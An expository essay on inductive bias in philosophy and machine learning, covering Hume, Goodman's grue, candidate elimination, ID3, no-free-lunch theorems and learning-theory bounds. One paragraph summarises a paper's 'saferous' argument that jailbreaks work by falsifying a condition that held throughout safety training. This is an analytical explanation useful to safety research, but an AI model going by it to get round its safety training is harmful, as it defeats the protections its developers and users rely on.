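# Choosing Among Competing Inductive Hypotheses

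## Hypotheses, evidence and preference

Inductive inference is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, as when someone who has often eaten bread expects the next loaf to nourish them. A finite set of observations fits many general claims that disagree about unobserved cases, so anyone who generalises must favour some claims over others. Philosophers ask what could justify the choice, and psychologists study how people make it. Machine learning systems, which derive predictions from data, must all include some way of choosing.

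*Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (Gordon and desJardins, 1995) gives a small example. A learner wants to know which toy blocks will stay put on a table, and has seen a small blue cube stay and a small red sphere roll off. One hypothesis that fits both observations is that small blue blocks are stable and small red ones are not. Another is that cubes are stable and spheres are not. The colour hypothesis predicts that a small blue sphere will stay, while the shape hypothesis predicts that it will roll. An adult picks shape without thinking, but relies on knowledge about spheres that doesn't come from these two observations.

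A *hypothesis* here is a claim or function that covers unobserved cases as well as observed ones. A *consistent hypothesis* contradicts none of the evidence so far. Mitchell (1997), in the lecture slides for his textbook *Machine Learning*, writes this condition as h(x) = c(x) for every example x in the data, where c(x) is the true label and h(x) is the label the hypothesis assigns. A *preference relation* ranks hypotheses to determine which one to adopt when several are consistent. The ranking may be partial. For example, it may put shape above colour but leave shape and size unranked. An *inductive bias* is anything other than consistency with the data that makes a learner choose one generalisation over another.

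"Bias" is a neutral term here. Waters and Honenberger (2024), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, note that many writers define bias as error or unfairness. They propose a broader definition, the breaking of a relevant symmetry. Under this definition, a learner that treats two equally consistent hypotheses unequally is biased, even if it harms no one.

### Hume's problem

In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), David Hume could find no argument that justifies inferring unobserved cases from observed ones, such as concluding that a loaf will nourish us because similar-looking bread has done so before. He allows two kinds of argument. A demonstrative argument works by reason alone, as in geometry, and can establish only what it would be contradictory to deny. It can't show that the next loaf will nourish us, because there is no contradiction in a familiar-looking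 loaf that fails to nourish, just as there is none in trees that flourish in December. A probable argument draws on experience, so it has to assume that the future will resemble the past. Since that assumption is what needs support, the argument is "evidently going in a circle".

Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, sets out the argument premise by premise and calls the missing assumption the Uniformity Principle. Some philosophers she surveys grant that reasoning from first principles cannot show that the next loaf *will* nourish, but try to use such reasoning to show that it *probably* will. Others deny that an inference needs a chain of reasoning behind it to be justified. A significant number of philosophers accept that the problem has no solution. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) credits machine learning with showing that inductive procedures can produce models with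 substantial predictive power, but adds that the philosophical problem remains. The same circularity arises when designers defend a bias by citing earlier problems on which it worked, a practice that *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes as common.

Even if we grant Hume's missing premise that the future resembles the past, we still can't predict what the blue sphere will do, because the resemblance could be in colour or in shape. The philosopher Nelson Goodman later based a riddle on this problem. Besides assuming that regularities continue, a learner needs some way to tell which regularity to carry forward.

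### Why a learner without a bias cannot generalise

Computer scientists met the same difficulty when they tried to write programs that learn from examples. Gordon and desJardins quote Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another ...", but they widen the term to include consistency. Mitchell's narrower definition is more useful here because it isolates the part of the choice that the data do not determine.

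Mitchell argued that a learner with no such basis can only repeat its data. His textbook illustrates this with the task of learning on which days a certain person enjoys a sport. Six attributes describe each day: sky, temperature, humidity, wind, water and forecast. The sky has three possible values and each of the others has two, so there are 3 × 2⁵ = 96 possible days. There are 2⁹⁶ (roughly 8 × 10²⁸) ways to sort those days into enjoyable and not enjoyable.

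If the learner admits every possible sorting of the 96 days as a hypothesis, four labelled days rule out all but 2⁹² of them. For any unseen day, each surviving hypothesis that labels it enjoyable has a counterpart that labels it not enjoyable and agrees on the other 95 days. The survivors therefore split evenly on every unseen day. A fifth example removes half of the remaining hypotheses and leaves the same even split on the days still unseen. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in *The Bias Involved in Version-Space Learning*, reaches the same result from the two extremes. The most general consistent hypothesis labels every unseen case positive, the most specific labels every unseen case negative, and the data do not favour either one. Riddle (1998), in lecture notes on Mitchell's book, writes that such a learner has "no rational basis for classifying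 any unseen instances".

A learner can avoid inductive bias only by making no predictions about new cases. Weighting the hypotheses and choosing the side with more weight doesn't avoid it, because unequal weights are a bias. The no-free-lunch theorems extend this point to learners of every design by proving that no learner beats chance on unseen cases when all possible target functions count equally. Memorising the data and giving a fallback answer for everything else also involves a bias. The University of Regina's *Inductive Inference*, a set of teaching notes, lists three rows of values for x, y and z: 2, 3, 5; 4, 6, 10; and 5, 2, 7. The equation x + y = z fits them all, and so does a lookup table that stores the three values of y and answers 1 for anything else. When x and z are both 0, the equation gives y = 0 and the table gives y = 1. The default of 1 is as much an inductive bias as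 the equation is, though few people would expect it to be right.

In his 1997 slides Mitchell turns the argument into a formal definition. The inductive bias of a learner L is any minimal set of assertions B such that, for every target concept, its training data D and every new case x,

(B ∧ D ∧ x) ⊢ L(x, D),

where ⊢ means "logically entails" and L(x, D) is the label that L gives to x after training on D. Add the right premises, in other words, and the inductive leap becomes a deduction. This does not answer Hume, because it moves his question to B: the deduction is only as good as the added premises, and the data do not supply them. It does make the premises explicit, and a critic can then ask whether they suit the problem at hand.

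### Restriction and preference

A *restriction bias* excludes some hypotheses from the start, while a *preference bias* ranks some of the admitted hypotheses above others. The terminology varies. The *Foundations of Computational Agents* textbook also uses the term language bias, and Dietterich, in *Machine Learning*, uses "restricted hypothesis space bias". Gordon and desJardins draw a related distinction between representational bias, which determines the hypotheses a system can express, and procedural bias, which determines the order in which it considers them.

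Candidate elimination, an algorithm in Mitchell's textbook, restricts the hypotheses it considers. For the sport problem it allows only conjunctions, such as "the sky is sunny and the wind is strong", in which each attribute either has a required value or does not matter. There are 4 × 3⁵ of these, plus one that rejects every day, which makes 973 (the slides mistakenly print 975), compared with 2⁹⁶ possible ways to sort the days into enjoyable and not enjoyable. The algorithm keeps track of the most specific and the most general conjunctions that fit the data. A positive example widens the specific boundary just enough to include it, and a negative example narrows the general boundary just enough to exclude it. After Mitchell's four days, only six conjunctions remain. They agree on some days that the learner has never seen. For example, all six classify a sunny, warm day with normal humidity,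 strong wind, cool water and a changing forecast as enjoyable. If the wind is light instead, three classify the day as enjoyable and three do not, so the algorithm returns "don't know".

Excluding some hypotheses makes these predictions possible, but it can also exclude the correct one. Suppose the person enjoys the sport when the sky is sunny or cloudy but not when it is rainy, everything else being equal. The narrowest conjunction that covers both a sunny day and a cloudy day can't include a condition on the sky, so it also covers the rainy day. No conjunction fits all three examples, and the algorithm has no hypotheses left. One mislabelled day can have the same effect.

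ID3, a program that grows decision trees, ranks hypotheses without excluding any in advance. A decision tree is a branching series of questions about attributes that ends in a yes or a no, and for any possible classification of the cases, some tree produces it. Mitchell's example has fourteen days, on nine of which someone plays tennis. ID3 starts with the question that has the highest information gain, which is the expected drop in uncertainty about the label, in bits. Outlook gains 0.246, humidity 0.151, wind 0.048 and temperature 0.029, so outlook goes at the top of the tree. All the overcast days are playing days, so that branch ends there. Humidity then separates the sunny days perfectly and wind separates the rainy ones, so ID3 stops without using temperature.

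The four attributes allow 36 different days, of which 22 do not appear in the data, so 2²² ways of labeling the days (about 4.2 million) agree with all fourteen examples. A larger tree could test more attributes on overcast days and classify a cool, humid one with weak wind as no, since the data do not contain that combination. ID3 does not build that tree because it stops growing a branch as soon as the examples on it agree. Mitchell describes the resulting bias as approximately a preference for the shortest tree. It is only approximate because ID3 picks one attribute at a time and never revises an earlier pick.

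Riddle sums up the contrast: candidate elimination searches an incomplete space completely, and ID3 searches a complete space incompletely. Her notes call the preference bias more desirable. The reason is easy to see in the sunny-or-cloudy case, where ID3 could simply grow a slightly larger tree. Restriction has something to offer in return, though. Dietterich sets out a theorem for a finite set H of hypotheses and examples drawn at random. Once a learner has at least

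(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + ln|H|)

examples, any hypothesis in H that fits them all has an error below ε on new cases from the same source, with probability of at least 1 − δ. A small H needs few examples. The catch is that H may contain no hypothesis that fits. Learners with a soft preference over a very large space avoid that trap, but *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* notes that they cannot guarantee against overfitting, which is fitting accidents of the data, unless the preference happens to suit the problem.

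Many learners combine the two. Riddle gives the example of a program that considers only linear functions and then uses a particular tuning method to choose one.

### Two claims about a uniform procedure

Even if every learner needs a bias, the same bias might work for every problem. A *uniform inductive procedure* is one fixed way of going from evidence to hypothesis, used in every domain. The claim that induction is uniform can be normative (one such procedure is right for all problems) or descriptive (people all use one). Hume kept the corresponding questions apart. He granted that people infer from past to future and asked what reasoning supports these inferences. Henderson explains that Hume attributed the inferences themselves to custom, meaning that repeated experience of two things together leads the mind to expect the second on meeting the first. This account of how minds work can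 be correct even if nothing justifies the expectation.

Neither claim implies the other. If everybody in a population generalised by colour, whatever the objects, the descriptive claim would be true of them. But this habit works well for strawberries and badly for the blue sphere, and if every alternative procedure also failed somewhere, the normative claim would be false. Conversely, one ranking of hypotheses could be right for every problem while only half the population followed it and the other half judged each new object by the remembered object it most resembled. The normative claim would then be true and the descriptive claim false.

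Researchers combine the descriptive and normative claims in mixed ways. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, take seriously the idea that a few principles, rather than an encyclopedic list of heuristics, could explain human and animal intelligence, which is close to the descriptive claim. They also read the no-free-lunch theorem as ruling out any completely general-purpose learning algorithm, which counts against the normative claim. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) agrees that every algorithm has a bias that is good in some domains and not in others, but says more cautiously that this lesson "might give the impression" that nothing domain-general is left to say about successful learning.

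Evidence can count against either claim only if it is clear what stays fixed, for instance a ranking by simplicity in a stated language, and what may vary with the subject matter. Gordon and desJardins discuss systems that change their bias as they learn, and remark that such a system is itself just another bias. By the same reasoning, "use whatever bias suits the domain" is a single procedure, and if that counted as uniformity, the uniformity claim would be trivially true.

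Proofs are the main way to assess the normative claim. They can show what evidence and logic leave open, or what a given ranking achieves under stated assumptions. Comparisons of learning systems across many tasks are also relevant to this claim, because a procedure that is right for everything should not repeatedly do worse than specialised ones. But these comparisons cover only the tasks that somebody chose to include, and extending their results to new tasks is itself an induction. The main evidence on the descriptive claim comes from experiments that give people the same examples and record how they generalise. One reliable difference between people, or between domains, counts against the claim more than agreement on a single task supports it. Case studies from science can inform both claims, since they record which hypotheses scientists favoured and how those hypotheses fared.

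Experiments on neural networks can reveal a preference that nobody designed. For that reason, according to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, the discussion is often more about why the networks succeed than about how a learner ought to proceed. Finding such a preference supports the normative claim only when there is also evidence that the preference helps across problems, and it is relevant to human reasoning only to the extent that people and networks learn alike.

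## Proofs that evidence alone does not select a hypothesis

### Green, grue and entrenchment

Goodman set out his riddle in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954) with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and examined before a certain time t, or blue and not examined before t. Let t be midnight tonight. Every emerald examined so far is green, so every one is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore have the same supporting cases and no counterexamples, but the first predicts that an emerald dug up tomorrow will be green, and the second predicts that it will be blue. If the grue hypothesis is true, the emeralds still in the ground at midnight have been blue all along, so no stone has to change colour.

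Russell (1986), in *Preliminary Steps Toward the Automation of Induction*, explains that Goodman was arguing against Rudolf Carnap and others, who had hoped to work out a claim's probability from its instances and syntactic form alone. The two claims about emeralds have the same form and the same instances, yet nobody believes the second.

An obvious objection is that "grue" is an artificial word. Russell lists philosophers who object that such words are disjunctive, that nobody could teach them by pointing, or that they are tied to a position in time. In his lecture notes *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, Speaks (2006) groups the objections under reference to times and places, limits on how a word may be defined, and unnatural properties. Goodman answered the objection about time with a second word, "bleen", which applies to things that are blue and examined before t, or green and not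 examined before t. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", and could object that our word is the one that mentions a time. Russell adds an imaginary insect, the bond-weevil, which lives only on treasury bonds that have not reached their fixed date of maturity. A property that switches on a set date would be natural to the weevil.

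Calling "grue" artificial therefore ranks hypotheses in familiar terms above those in unfamiliar ones. The ranking may well be good, but it doesn't come from the emeralds, which would look the same to someone who ranked the hypotheses the other way round. A programmer could try to avoid the problem by never giving a machine such words. Russell replies that learning programs need to coin new terms, and that a program without common sense is quite likely to coin some as absurd as "grue".

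Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, apply the riddle to the safety of language models. They define "saferous" as safe while some condition E holds and dangerous otherwise. If E held throughout a model's training, every example of a safe answer was also saferous, so the examples give no reason to prefer "safe", the reading the developers intended. They suggest that most jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, work by making some such condition false.

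According to Speaks, Goodman thought that Hume's demand for a justification of induction could not be met and did not need to be. We justify a deduction by showing that it follows the rules of deduction, and the remaining task for induction is to state its rules. Goodman called a predicate *projectible* if we may properly extend it from observed cases to unobserved ones, and he tied this to *entrenchment*, or how often people have extended the predicate in the past. On his solution, when two hypotheses conflict, we should prefer the one with the much better entrenched predicate. People have made many predictions with "green" and hardly any with "grue", so we should expect emeralds to be green.

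This rule gives a preference relation, and it matches what people do. But entrenchment is a record of earlier preferences. In a community that had always spoken of grue and bleen, the same rule would lead people to expect a blue stone tomorrow. The rule also offers little help in choosing between two newly coined predicates. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, an article Cambridge University Press put online in 2022, concludes that entrenchment fails as a solution, just like the proposals Goodman rejected.

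### The counting proof

Grue is only one rival to green. To count a hypothesis's rivals, suppose there are n possible inputs and each hypothesis is a function that assigns one of k values to every input. There are k choices for each input, so there are kⁿ functions.

Now suppose a learner observes the true values at m different inputs, where m is less than n. A function consistent with these observations must have the observed values in those m rows. Each of the other n − m rows can have any of the k values, so k^(n−m) functions are consistent with the observations.

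For any unseen input x′ and any value y′, the surviving functions that give y′ at x′ have n − m − 1 free rows, so there are k^(n−m−1) of them. This number is the same for every y′, so the survivors are split equally among the k values at x′. A learner whose prediction depends only on the observations makes the same prediction whichever survivor is the true function, so it is right for exactly one in k of them. In Mitchell's example of 96 days of sport, n = 96, k = 2 and m = 4.

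Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland work an example with n = k = 19, where inputs and values both run from 0 to 18 and arithmetic is modulo 19 (only the remainder after division by 19 counts). A learner observes f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11 and has to predict f(0). Of the 19¹⁶ functions that fit (about 288 quintillion), 19¹⁵ (about 15 quintillion) give each possible value of f(0).

Most people would guess f(x) = x, which predicts 0. Another candidate is

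x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 (mod 19).

The product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so this cubic agrees with f(x) = x at every observed point, but at 0 it gives 9.

Restricting the learner to polynomials of degree three or less cuts the possible functions to 19⁴ = 130,321, but after these three observations the restriction does not help at all to determine f(0). The polynomials that still fit have the form x + c(x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), where c is any number from 0 to 18. At 0 this equals 9c, which takes each of the nineteen values once as c varies. The nineteen remaining polynomials therefore leave f(0) as undetermined as the 288 quintillion functions did.

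With a smaller class, the data do select one function. Only 19² = 361 functions have the form ax + b. Two observations determine one of them, and the third confirms it. That looks like good evidence for f(x) = x. However, there are also 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. Two observations again determine one, the third again confirms it, and this function predicts f(0) = 9. Ebtekar and his co-authors admit that this class feels like cheating, since they took its leading terms from the cubic after seeing the data, but they ask why the class of straight lines doesn't feel tailored too. Preferring low-degree polynomials isn't a safe general rule either. The step function that equals 0 for inputs up to 9 and 10 for larger inputs is simple to describe, yet low-degree polynomials fit it very badly.

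Measuring the classes more carefully doesn't break the tie. For yes-or-no labels, the standard measure of capacity is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of cases that a class can label in every possible way. Suppose we reverse the labels that every hypothesis in a class gives to some fixed set of cases. Different patterns of labels stay different, so the number of patterns and the VC dimension don't change. If the fixed set is everything that nobody examines before t, the reversal turns green hypotheses into grue ones. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* extends the point to other common measures and concludes that capacity depends only on how flexible a class is, not on which functions are in it.

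### What equal weights do to the posterior

A learner might try to stay neutral by giving every function the same prior probability, 1/kⁿ. Observations then rule out the functions that don't fit and leave the rest equally probable. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the value y′ at an unseen input is the share of the survivors that give that value:

P(f(x′) = y′ | data) = k^(n−m−1) / k^(n−m) = 1/k.

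In the example, the probability that f(0) = 0 is 1/19 before the learner makes any observations, is still 1/19 after three, and would be 1/19 after eighteen.

Testing hypotheses on fresh data does not help a neutral learner either. Suppose a statistician picks a function at random from those that fit the three observations and tests it on five more inputs. It passes with probability 1/19⁵, or about one in 2.5 million. If the statistician keeps drawing until some function passes, that function is correct on all eight inputs but no better than a random guess on the remaining eleven. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland point out that scientists do better because they choose which hypotheses to test. These choices introduce bias as the scientists test one idea after another, whereas a Bayesian puts it into the prior at the start.

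### The theorems of Wolpert and Watanabe

David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem turns this count into a statement about learners' average performance. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, introduce it with an example in which a learner predicts on each of three mornings whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier bowls turned out. There are 2³ = 8 possible histories. A learner needs a prediction for each of the seven possible sequences of earlier outcomes, including the empty one on the first morning, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible learners. On any morning, one outcome makes the learner right and the other makes it wrong, so every pattern of hits and misses belongs to exactly one history. Each learner therefore makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two in another three, and three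 in the last. A learner that expects tasty bowls to follow tasty ones has the same overall record as one that expects the reverse.

Wolpert's theorem covers classification with two labels and a finite number n of possible inputs. The link between inputs and labels may involve chance, so a *learning situation* D is a probability distribution over pairs of an input and a label. A learner A receives a sample S of m examples from D, with m smaller than n, and returns a classifier A(S). Write L(A(S)) for the probability that this classifier mislabels a new case from D that is not in the sample. Then

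E[L(A(S))] = 1/2 for every learner A,

where the expectation E averages over samples and, with equal weight, over all learning situations.

The theorem depends on four assumptions. The learner may use only the data. Each prediction is scored as simply right or wrong, and the theorem can fail under other scoring rules. Only predictions on unseen cases count, although most learning theory scores a classifier on seen and unseen cases together. Every way of labelling the inputs gets equal weight, but in Wolpert's version the inputs themselves may occur with any frequencies.

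Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Cross-validation, for example, is a standard method that trains several candidates on part of the data and keeps the one that does best on the rest. He argued that it has no more formal justification than anti-cross-validation, which keeps the one that does worst.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald name Satosi Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem of 1969 as a precursor. The theorem concerns similarity, which a learner might hope to use instead of ranking hypotheses. Suppose a finite vocabulary sorts objects into d distinguishable kinds, and every combination of the basic terms with "and", "or" and "not" counts as a predicate. Each predicate then amounts to a set of kinds, so there are 2^d predicates. A predicate applies to two given kinds if its set contains both, and each of the other d − 2 kinds may or may not be in the set. Any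 two different kinds therefore share exactly 2^(d−2) predicates. If similarity is the number of shared predicates, and all predicates count equally, an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as that swan is to any other swan distinguishable from it.

Gordon and desJardins's example of toy blocks illustrates this. Two colours and two shapes make four kinds of block and sixteen predicates. A blue cube shares four predicates with a blue sphere, including "blue" and "blue or a cube", and four with a red sphere, including "blue if and only if a cube". Judging the two blue blocks to be more alike requires giving "blue" more weight than "blue if and only if a cube". People who generalise by similarity to remembered examples therefore depend on a preference as much as people who look for rules do.

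### Past problems do not supply the bias

Russell proposes that experience supplies the missing preference through higher-level regularities, which support or undermine an induction. In his example, a traveller meets her first Italian, hears him speak Italian, and concludes that all Italians do. When she learns that he is called Giuseppe, she doesn't conclude that all Italians are called Giuseppe. She has one instance in each case, but she knows from other countries that compatriots mostly share a language and have a variety of names. Russell argues against grue with another such regularity, that whole classes of objects do not, as a rule, change their intrinsic properties on a particular date. He quotes Goodman's own remark that in judging a projection "we have and use a good deal of other relevant knowledge".

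This account convincingly explains how people reject particular bad hypotheses. But the higher-level regularities are also generalisations from observed cases. They may rest on still higher ones, and Russell accepts that the chain ends in simple enumeration of instances, where the grue problem arises again.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* turns this worry into a theorem about learning to learn. A learner faces N problems, each of which is a function from n inputs to k values, and sees the first m functions in full. If every possible function is given a number, the sequence of problems is itself a function that assigns one of kⁿ numbers to each position from 1 to N. The counting proof therefore applies to the sequence, with N in place of n and kⁿ in place of k. There are k^((N−m)n) ways to continue the sequence, and each of the kⁿ possible functions comes next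 in exactly k^((N−m−1)n) of them. Even if the first hundred problems were all straight lines, the count would not favor a straight line for the next one.

This result also applies to evolution. The same authors imagine an infinite population in which each creature computes a fixed function from 19 inputs to 19 values. Each day the creatures receive one input, and only those that answer correctly survive. After the inputs 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors are right about those three. If the original population contained every function equally often, only one survivor in nineteen gets the fourth day's new input right. Selection has the same effect here as Bayes' rule with an equal-weight prior. It would do better if simple functions had been more common at the start. The authors think this is likely in real biology, where simple mechanisms arise more often by chance.

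The theorem still allows a learner to gain a great deal from solving many problems, if it assumes that new problems resemble old ones in a stated respect. But this assumption is about the sequence of problems, and no number of solved problems entails it.

### Is equal weighting neutral?

The counting is correct, but Wolpert's conclusion that all algorithms are equivalent also requires giving every learning situation equal weight. Critics objected to this assumption almost at once. In 1995 Rao and colleagues, whose argument Sterkenburg and Grünwald retrace, showed that the averaging makes the result trivial. It assumes that both labels are equally likely for each unseen case, whatever the learner has seen, so every guess is right half the time. They described this as "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". George Boole had already noticed in 1854 that if each ball in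 a bag is equally likely to be black or white, earlier draws don't affect what we should expect of later ones. Carnap rejected a similar measure in 1950 because, under it, experience never influences expectations.

An equal-weight prior is therefore a strong opinion. Gerhard Schurz points out that equal weights on endless sequences of two outcomes imply, with probability 1, that each outcome's frequency will settle at one half and that no computer program could generate the sequence.

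"Equal weight" also depends on what one counts. In the oatmeal example, giving each of the eight histories equal weight leaves the chance of a tasty third bowl at 1/2 after two tasty ones. Suppose instead that we give equal weight to each possible *number* of tasty bowls (0, 1, 2 or 3) and divide it equally among the histories with that number. The history with three tasty bowls then has probability 1/4, and the history with two tasty bowls followed by a bad one has probability 1/12. After two tasty bowls, the chance of a third is (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4, so this prior allows learning from past bowls, unlike the first.

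Wolpert anticipated the objection. He granted that some algorithms would do better than others under other weightings, but replied that as many weightings favour one algorithm as favour its rival, so the equal weighting is the average case. He argued that the user of an algorithm must show that the true weighting favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this argument assumes an equal weighting of the weightings themselves, which needs a defence just as much as an equal weighting of situations. They also think that several of Wolpert's critics conceded too much by responding that the real world is regular, since Wolpert never denied this but asked for a formal justification for believing it. In their view, Wolpert is the one who needs to provide an argument, because it is his claim that depends on a particular weighting.

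It is hard to see what such an argument would look like. Nobody has explained what it means for learning problems to have objective chances, and philosophers and statisticians long ago abandoned the idea that logic alone singles out equal weights. Wolpert's earlier and more modest formulation, from 1992, is sound. We can't rule out *a priori* that we live in a world where learning is impossible, so we can't work out how to generalise by *a priori* reasoning alone.

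A weaker theorem also holds, and it needs no weights. Every learner that uses only data does badly in some situation where another learner does well. The argument goes back to Hilary Putnam in 1963. Given any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, we can build a sequence by running the program at each step and writing down the opposite of its prediction. The program gets every digit wrong, but the procedure is computable, so a second program can follow it and get every digit right. The textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David includes a version for classification. If a learner sees no more than half of the possible inputs, there is a situation where its expected error rate is at least a quarter and another learner makes no errors.

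### Guarantees relative to a model

No learner succeeds everywhere, yet learning theory proves that some methods are better than others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that these results are compatible because the no-free-lunch theorems are about functions with a single input, the data, whereas many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a *model*. The user has to supply the model, which may be a class of hypotheses or a prior. Empirical risk minimisation, for example, needs a class of hypotheses F and returns whichever hypothesis in F makes the fewest errors on the sample.

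For a finite F and m independent examples from one source, the expected error of the chosen hypothesis on new cases exceeds that of the best hypothesis in F by at most

√(ln|F| / 2m).

With a million hypotheses and 10,000 examples, this is about 2.6 percentage points. Squaring the number of hypotheses to a trillion raises it only to 3.7. The bound holds for any source. A method that picks the hypothesis with the *most* errors on the sample is guaranteed to come equally close to the worst hypothesis in F. Cross-validation likewise comes close to the best of the candidates it compares, and anti-cross-validation to the worst. Someone who claims that cross-validation and anti-cross-validation are equally justified has to hold that getting nearly the best available result is no better than getting nearly the worst.

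These bounds do not contradict Wolpert's theorem. If labels are random and there are very many inputs, every hypothesis in a small class is wrong about half the time, so a method that finds the best hypothesis has no advantage over one that finds the worst. The choice of method matters whenever some hypotheses in F are clearly better than others.

The guarantees do not cover the choice of the hypothesis class F. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* separates a classifier's error into estimation error, which is how far the classifier falls short of the best hypothesis in the class, and approximation error, which is the error of that best hypothesis. The bound limits only the estimation error. The 361 straight lines and the 361 tailored cubics get the same bound, and a learner that uses the wrong class will reliably come close to the best hypothesis in that class, which is still a poor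 one. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) argues more generally that one can justify a method as working well relative to a model, but that no model has an absolute justification.

The bound also requires new cases to come from the same source as the old ones, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge is a version of Hume's assumption that the future will resemble the past. They draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who argued that Hume confused the claim that every induction needs some assumption with the stronger claim that every induction needs the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. If the assumptions are local to each induction, a critic can question them in turn, as people do in actual research. The answers will rest on further inductions with assumptions of their own, so Hume's circle becomes a regress, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not claim to have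 stopped.

Their reply also bears on whether a single inductive procedure could be right for every problem. A method that leaves its model unspecified can be sound in every domain, but it makes no predictions until someone supplies a model. The method then becomes a function of the data alone, and it fails in some situations where another learner succeeds.

The proofs establish that a learner needs some preference among hypotheses and that no preference succeeds in every conceivable situation. They do not establish that all preferences are equally good. Gordon Belot studied the prediction of endless sequences and proved, for several standards of success, that every computable learner has a rival that succeeds wherever it does and in other situations as well. In that setting no learner is best, but some are strictly better than others, even without weighting the situations. The proofs also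 do not rule out that one preference suits all the problems that people and machines actually meet. Those problems are a tiny and perhaps very unusual part of the 19¹⁹ functions in the example, let alone of everything that is logically possible.

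## How a preference over hypotheses is expressed

A learner must express its preference over hypotheses in a form it can apply to evidence, such as an ordered list, a set of probabilities, a penalty for complexity or a ranking of possible worlds. One form can often be translated into another, but the translation may lose some information.

### The relation and the rule

Let H be the set of hypotheses that a learner considers, and write h ⪯ g for "h is at least as good as g". A preference relation on H is any relation ⪯ that is *reflexive* (h ⪯ h for every h) and *transitive* (if h ⪯ g and g ⪯ f, then h ⪯ f). It is *total* if h ⪯ g or g ⪯ h for every pair h and g, and *partial* if it leaves some pairs unranked. Two hypotheses are tied if each is at least as good as the other, and incomparable if neither is. If h ⪯ g but not g ⪯ h, the learner strictly prefers h to g, written h ≺ g.

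The learner discards every hypothesis that contradicts the evidence and adopts a most preferred one from the rest. This is an h such that no remaining g is preferred to h, written g ≺ h.

A finite set of consistent hypotheses always contains one to which no other is strictly preferred. A search that moves to a strictly better hypothesis whenever there is one can't return to an earlier hypothesis, because the preference is transitive, so it must stop. In an infinite set, the search may go on forever. *On the Solvability of Inductive Problems* (Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets, 2016) gives an example that amounts to guessing a whole number from true reports of the form "at most k", where k eventually equals the number. If the number is 7, no report ever rules out the numbers from 0 to 6, so the learner can settle on 7 only by preferring it to all of them. The same holds for every other number.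 The only ranking that works therefore places every number above all smaller ones, so it has no best element before the first report.

A ranking is *well-founded* if it contains no endless chain of better and better hypotheses. Requiring this guarantees a best hypothesis, but it makes the number problem unsolvable, as Baltag and colleagues show. But if the requirement is dropped, then before the first report, for every k, the learner believes that the number is greater than k, and no number satisfies all those beliefs.

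When several consistent hypotheses tie for first place, the learner can pick one by a further rule, or it can adopt the weaker claim that one of them is true and wait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) gives the example of causal graphs, which are diagrams showing which variables directly influence others. Suppose a learner considers the graphs that explain the correlations so far and prefers the one with the fewest links. If several graphs tie, the learner must withhold judgement to keep its changes of mind to a minimum. Picking one may lead to the truth sooner, but it risks an extra change of mind.

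When two hypotheses are incomparable, the learner has the same options as when they are tied. But a hypothesis that beats one of two tied hypotheses also beats the other, while a hypothesis that beats one of two incomparable hypotheses may be incomparable with the other. A numerical score can't express incomparability, because given any two numbers, either they are equal or one is larger.

It also matters whether the learner ranks single generalisations or whole theories. *In Search of a Consistent World View* (Kalliokoski, 2008) found that generalisations that look plausible one at a time can jointly contradict experience. Suppose all the ravens seen so far are black, all the animals seen on a certain island are white, and a raven of unknown colour lives on the island. "All ravens are black" and "all animals on the island are white" are each consistent with the evidence, but they can't both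 be true. A learner that ranks whole theories has to choose between them.

### Lists

The simplest total ranking is a list h₁, h₂, h₃, …. The learner conjectures the first hypothesis on the list that is consistent with the data so far. E. Mark Gold, who helped found formal learning theory in the 1960s, called this procedure *identification by enumeration*.

Suppose h_k is the first correct hypothesis on the list. The data never contradict it, so the learner never moves past it. The learner also never returns to a hypothesis it has dropped, because later data can't undo a contradiction. It can therefore change its mind at most k − 1 times. If the data eventually contradict every hypothesis before h_k, the learner reaches h_k and stays there, though it may never know that h_k is correct.

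That last condition can fail when a learner sees only positive examples. A child who starts from "every string of words is grammatical" and hears only grammatical sentences will never meet a counterexample, so narrower hypotheses have to come earlier on the list. Sometimes no order works. Baltag and colleagues describe a problem that amounts to receiving reports of the form "at least k" about a quantity that is either a whole number or infinite. If the learner at some point prefers "infinite" to all the numbers that remain, it will fail whenever one of those numbers is correct, and if it never does, it will fail when the quantity is infinite.

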